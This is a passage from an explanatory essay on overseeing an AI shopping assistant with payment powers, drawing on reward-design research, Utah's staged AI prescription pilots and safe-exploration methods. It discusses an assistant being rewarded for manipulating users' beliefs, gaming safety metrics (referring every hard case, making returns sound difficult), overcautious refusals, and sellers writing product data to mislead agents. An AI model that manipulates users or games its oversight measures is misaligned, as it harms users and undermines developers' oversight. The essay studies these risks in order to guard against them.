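The method calculates the reward as if the assistant's proposal had not affected the user's beliefs. The developer chooses a default proposal, such as a plain list of products, prices and terms, and estimates what the user would have believed after reading it. The assistant is then rewarded only for purchases the user would have approved with those beliefs.

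Suppose 20 percent of users would buy an extended warranty after a plain description, and 50 percent would after an alarming story about repair bills. Ordinary training on completed purchases gives the story an average reward of 0.5 and the description 0.2. The path-specific objective gives both 0.2, so training does not favor the story.

The assistant also has no incentive to discourage the story. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, which requires the user's beliefs to hold up against influence that the assistant exerts without being rewarded for it. When they tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, it slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, so the simulation did not meet the stability condition.

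The method does not stop an agent from taking advantage of harm it didn't cause. In another of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, because the short path is worth 10 and the long one only 1. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path. But if the person has already fallen in, it takes the short one. Similarly, a shopping assistant trained this way would gain nothing by misleading a user about a price, but it might still profit from a mistake the user had already made.

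The method can also remove credit for good advice, because good advice often works by changing the user's beliefs. For example, a user may want a cheap printer until the assistant mentions what the ink costs. A default description that included the ink cost would fix this case, but the developer would need equally complete descriptions of everything else. The free trial would still be a problem, because many users would approve it after reading its terms and then forget to cancel.

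### Measures taken after the purchase

To detect forgotten subscriptions, the developer has to wait until free trials have turned into paid subscriptions. It could survey users 60 days after a purchase, show them everything they have paid since, and ask whether they would make the same choice again. Showing the charges matters because users who never noticed a renewal can't regret it. Users who have stopped using the assistant may not answer, and they are probably among the least satisfied.

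A long-run comparison group doesn't depend on who answers a survey. The developer could withhold the payment tool from a random tenth of eligible users for a year, then compare the two groups' spending, refunds and unused subscriptions. The comparison would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent in the share who pay for a subscription they don't use. Detecting a small change in mood would require nearly 40,000 per group.

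Wayfair's two-year experiment and Facebook's longer test of sending fewer notifications show how useful such comparisons can be. Like Wayfair's, this one would not detect harm that affects both groups, such as higher prices once sellers learn that assistants don't bargain. It would also withhold the tool from some users who might benefit from it.

The developer can use some of these measures to choose what the assistant recommends. For example, refunds and disputes could count against a seller. Companies have already added signals other than engagement to their rankings, as YouTube did with satisfaction surveys.

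*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulated a recommender that estimates whether an outing will be worth the time and cost of the journey. The 250 simulated travelers received suggestions for restaurants, museums and other places. The ordinary recommender left 39.7 percent of them worse off than their own choice would have. Suggesting only places with at least an estimated 30 percent chance of being worth the trip reduced that share to 31.4 percent and raised the share who were better off from 43.8 to 50.4 percent. The travelers were artificial and all went by car, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that declining to recommend can be useful.

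### Permission in stages

A developer can also begin with narrow permission and widen it as evidence accumulates, as Utah's medical pilots do. In October 2026, Nolla Health launched a one-year pilot in which software can issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the software accepts only mild to moderate cases and refers the rest to a doctor.

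Physician review loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Minimum length | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Four weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | Eight weeks | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
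| Later patients | – | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

The software can advance only if it meets safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's exemption to services in the approved plan. Nolla must label advertisements and disclose sponsorship, and it can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm the software causes.

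The patient numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. With 500 patients, it could be about 0.6 percent. The monthly sample is also a weak check on prescription errors that cause no visible side effects. If five occur in a month, a 10 percent sample has only a 41 percent chance of including any of them. Most of the protection probably comes from the short list, since doctors already know that the treatments on it are low-risk.

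Another Utah pilot sets higher standards. Legion's software, which renews prescriptions, must reach more than 98 percent agreement over 250 requests and then more than 99 percent over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Stages can also hold a system back. Doctronic, another company whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, was still in its first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the pilot. Board members had learned of it only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician still reviewed every decision. The department could cite that review as a safeguard while it gathered data.

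In the first stage for the payment tool, the assistant might fill a basket and leave every payment to the user. In the second, it could spend up to $20 at familiar shops and send a receipt that the user can dispute. Higher limits would follow only if delayed survey results and refund rates were good. Each stage must last longer than the harm takes to appear. For example, a four-week stage would end before most people noticed that a one-month trial had renewed.

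Sellers can adapt to a shopping assistant that makes payments, whereas acne does not adapt to the software that treats it. Few sellers would bother to design a trick for an assistant with 100 users, so the assistant could pass every early stage and be tricked only once it became popular. The developer must therefore be able to narrow its permission again.

### Learning about actions with no records

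Staged permission doesn't specify how often the assistant should use the new tool while the developer learns about it. Off-policy learning, which YouTube used to train a new policy on an older one's records, can't determine this by itself because those records contain no data about the new tool.

Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, offer a method for recommenders with new items. It aims to keep the average reward above a threshold with high probability, and the threshold can be 95 percent of what the old policy earned. To check this, it calculates a cautious estimate:

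lower estimate = average of (weight × reward) − margin for error

As at YouTube, the method gives a record more weight, up to a cap, if the new policy would make the recorded choice more often than the old policy did. More records reduce the margin of error. A new action has no records, so it adds nothing to the average, and the method in effect treats it as worth zero.

Suppose the assistant's work is worth $5 per task and the developer will accept an average of $4.75. If the assistant otherwise behaves as before, it can use the new tool in 5 percent of tasks even if those tasks produce nothing of value, because the other 95 percent still bring the average to $4.75. Allowing for a margin of error would lower that share.

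The calculation is valid only if a reward can't fall below zero, as Kiyohara and colleagues assume. A payment can lose money. Allowing for losses changes the limit to

highest share of tasks = accepted drop ÷ (usual value + largest loss)

| Largest possible loss | Highest share of tasks that can use the tool |
|---|---|
| $0 | 5% |
| $20 | 1% |
| $495 | 0.05% |

A tight spending limit therefore lets the developer learn faster. If the assistant can lose at most $20, it can try the tool in one task in 100, compared with one in 2,000 if it could lose $495.

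Kiyohara and colleagues tested the cautious method by having a program label documents, choosing from 8,000 familiar labels and 2,000 new ones. Two standard methods fell below the threshold in all 30 runs, whether the old policy was poor, medium or nearly optimal. The cautious method never fell below it, but it chose new labels only 1 to 9 percent of the time.

The method then lets the program update its policy several times and use earlier success to take more risk. If the first version of the assistant earns $5.50 per task against a threshold of $4.75, the second needs to average only $4.00. The guarantee covers the average across versions, so users of the second version can be worse off than the threshold suggests.

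With five updates, the program tried more new labels. When the old policy was already nearly optimal, the program fell below the threshold in two of 30 runs, which is within the method's permitted error rate. A much simpler rule did better in that setting. It followed the old policy 95 percent of the time and otherwise chose new labels at random. This rule tried twice as many new labels as the program, earned slightly more and never fell below the threshold. A developer whose assistant already works well might prefer the simple rule.

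The formal guarantee also assumes that at least one available policy meets the threshold. The method splits its records in two, and the guarantee assumes that imitating past successes in one half will produce a policy that passes the check on the other. Future tasks must also resemble past ones, which is doubtful if sellers adapt.

The guarantee also covers only the reward that the developer measures. If that reward is the immediate score from the software example, the free trial passes because it scores 1.75, compared with 1.10 for the link. A safe-learning method therefore needs a delayed measure of benefit, but waiting 60 days for each result slows learning.

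### The price of caution

Every restriction also blocks some good purchases. In Uğurel and Yabe's simulation, the average benefit per trip was 0.089 with the ordinary recommender and 0.231 with a moderately strict filter. The strictest filters blocked every suggestion, so the benefit fell to 0.052, the same as with no recommender and lower than with the ordinary, unfiltered one.

Doctronic's early results show both kinds of error in a real service. Out of every 1,000 requests, its software recommended about 720 renewals and sent 280 to a physician. Physicians thought about 87 of those 280 referrals were overly cautious. Among the 720 renewals, the first reviewer wanted more information in about 65 cases, and a second reviewer reduced that number to about 22. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, and the state has begun an independent review.

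The company says it can adjust the software to approve more renewals. That would help some of the 87 patients who may have waited needlessly, but it could also add to the 22 doubtful approvals. The right setting depends on how much worse a bad renewal is than a delay. With a payment tool, a refused purchase is usually a nuisance, so caution makes more sense for a $500 transfer to a stranger than for a bus ticket.

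A safety measure can become a target. Doctronic could raise agreement on renewals by referring every difficult case to a physician, without improving its judgement. A payment assistant that loses points for refunds could choose items too cheap to be worth returning, or make returns sound difficult. Wells Fargo's funding rate also became much less useful as a measure once sales credit depended on it.

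The developer can keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the result. This helps, but a developer that builds ten versions and always releases the one with the best survey results is still selecting for whatever raises those results. Changing the survey questions and reading a random sample of complaints would make the survey harder to exploit, though the figures would be harder to compare from year to year.

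### Where assistants differ from recommenders

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from recommenders, which usually have to guess what a person wants from past behavior. A user can tell an assistant "no subscriptions". The assistant can also reason that someone editing material from a single holiday has no use for a monthly plan, even if users tend to rate free trials highly. Training on ratings may weaken that judgement, but the assistant doesn't just look up the highest-scoring action each time. The theorems about optimizers therefore apply to it less directly than to the program in the imaginary shop.

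A user's instructions can also become a proxy for what the user wants. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a reliable laptop for work. The agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore its weight, its looks and the brands the user prefers. Unlike a list of recommendations, an assistant can ask about weight before it buys, but each question uses some of the attention the user also needs for confirmations.

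An assistant can also work for the user against a seller. Sun points out that it can compare several shops at once and is less affected by page design and countdown offers. It could clear a pre-ticked box that a hurried customer would miss. If the developer also let it cancel subscriptions, it could start the free trial, finish the holiday videos and cancel before the first charge. This added ability might make the worst action in the software example the best one.

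Sellers will respond, and Sun warns that they may write product data specifically to mislead agents. His argument also assumes an agent that acts only for its user. A company that runs an assistant may earn money from advertisers or from the sales, which would give it a reason to leave the box ticked.
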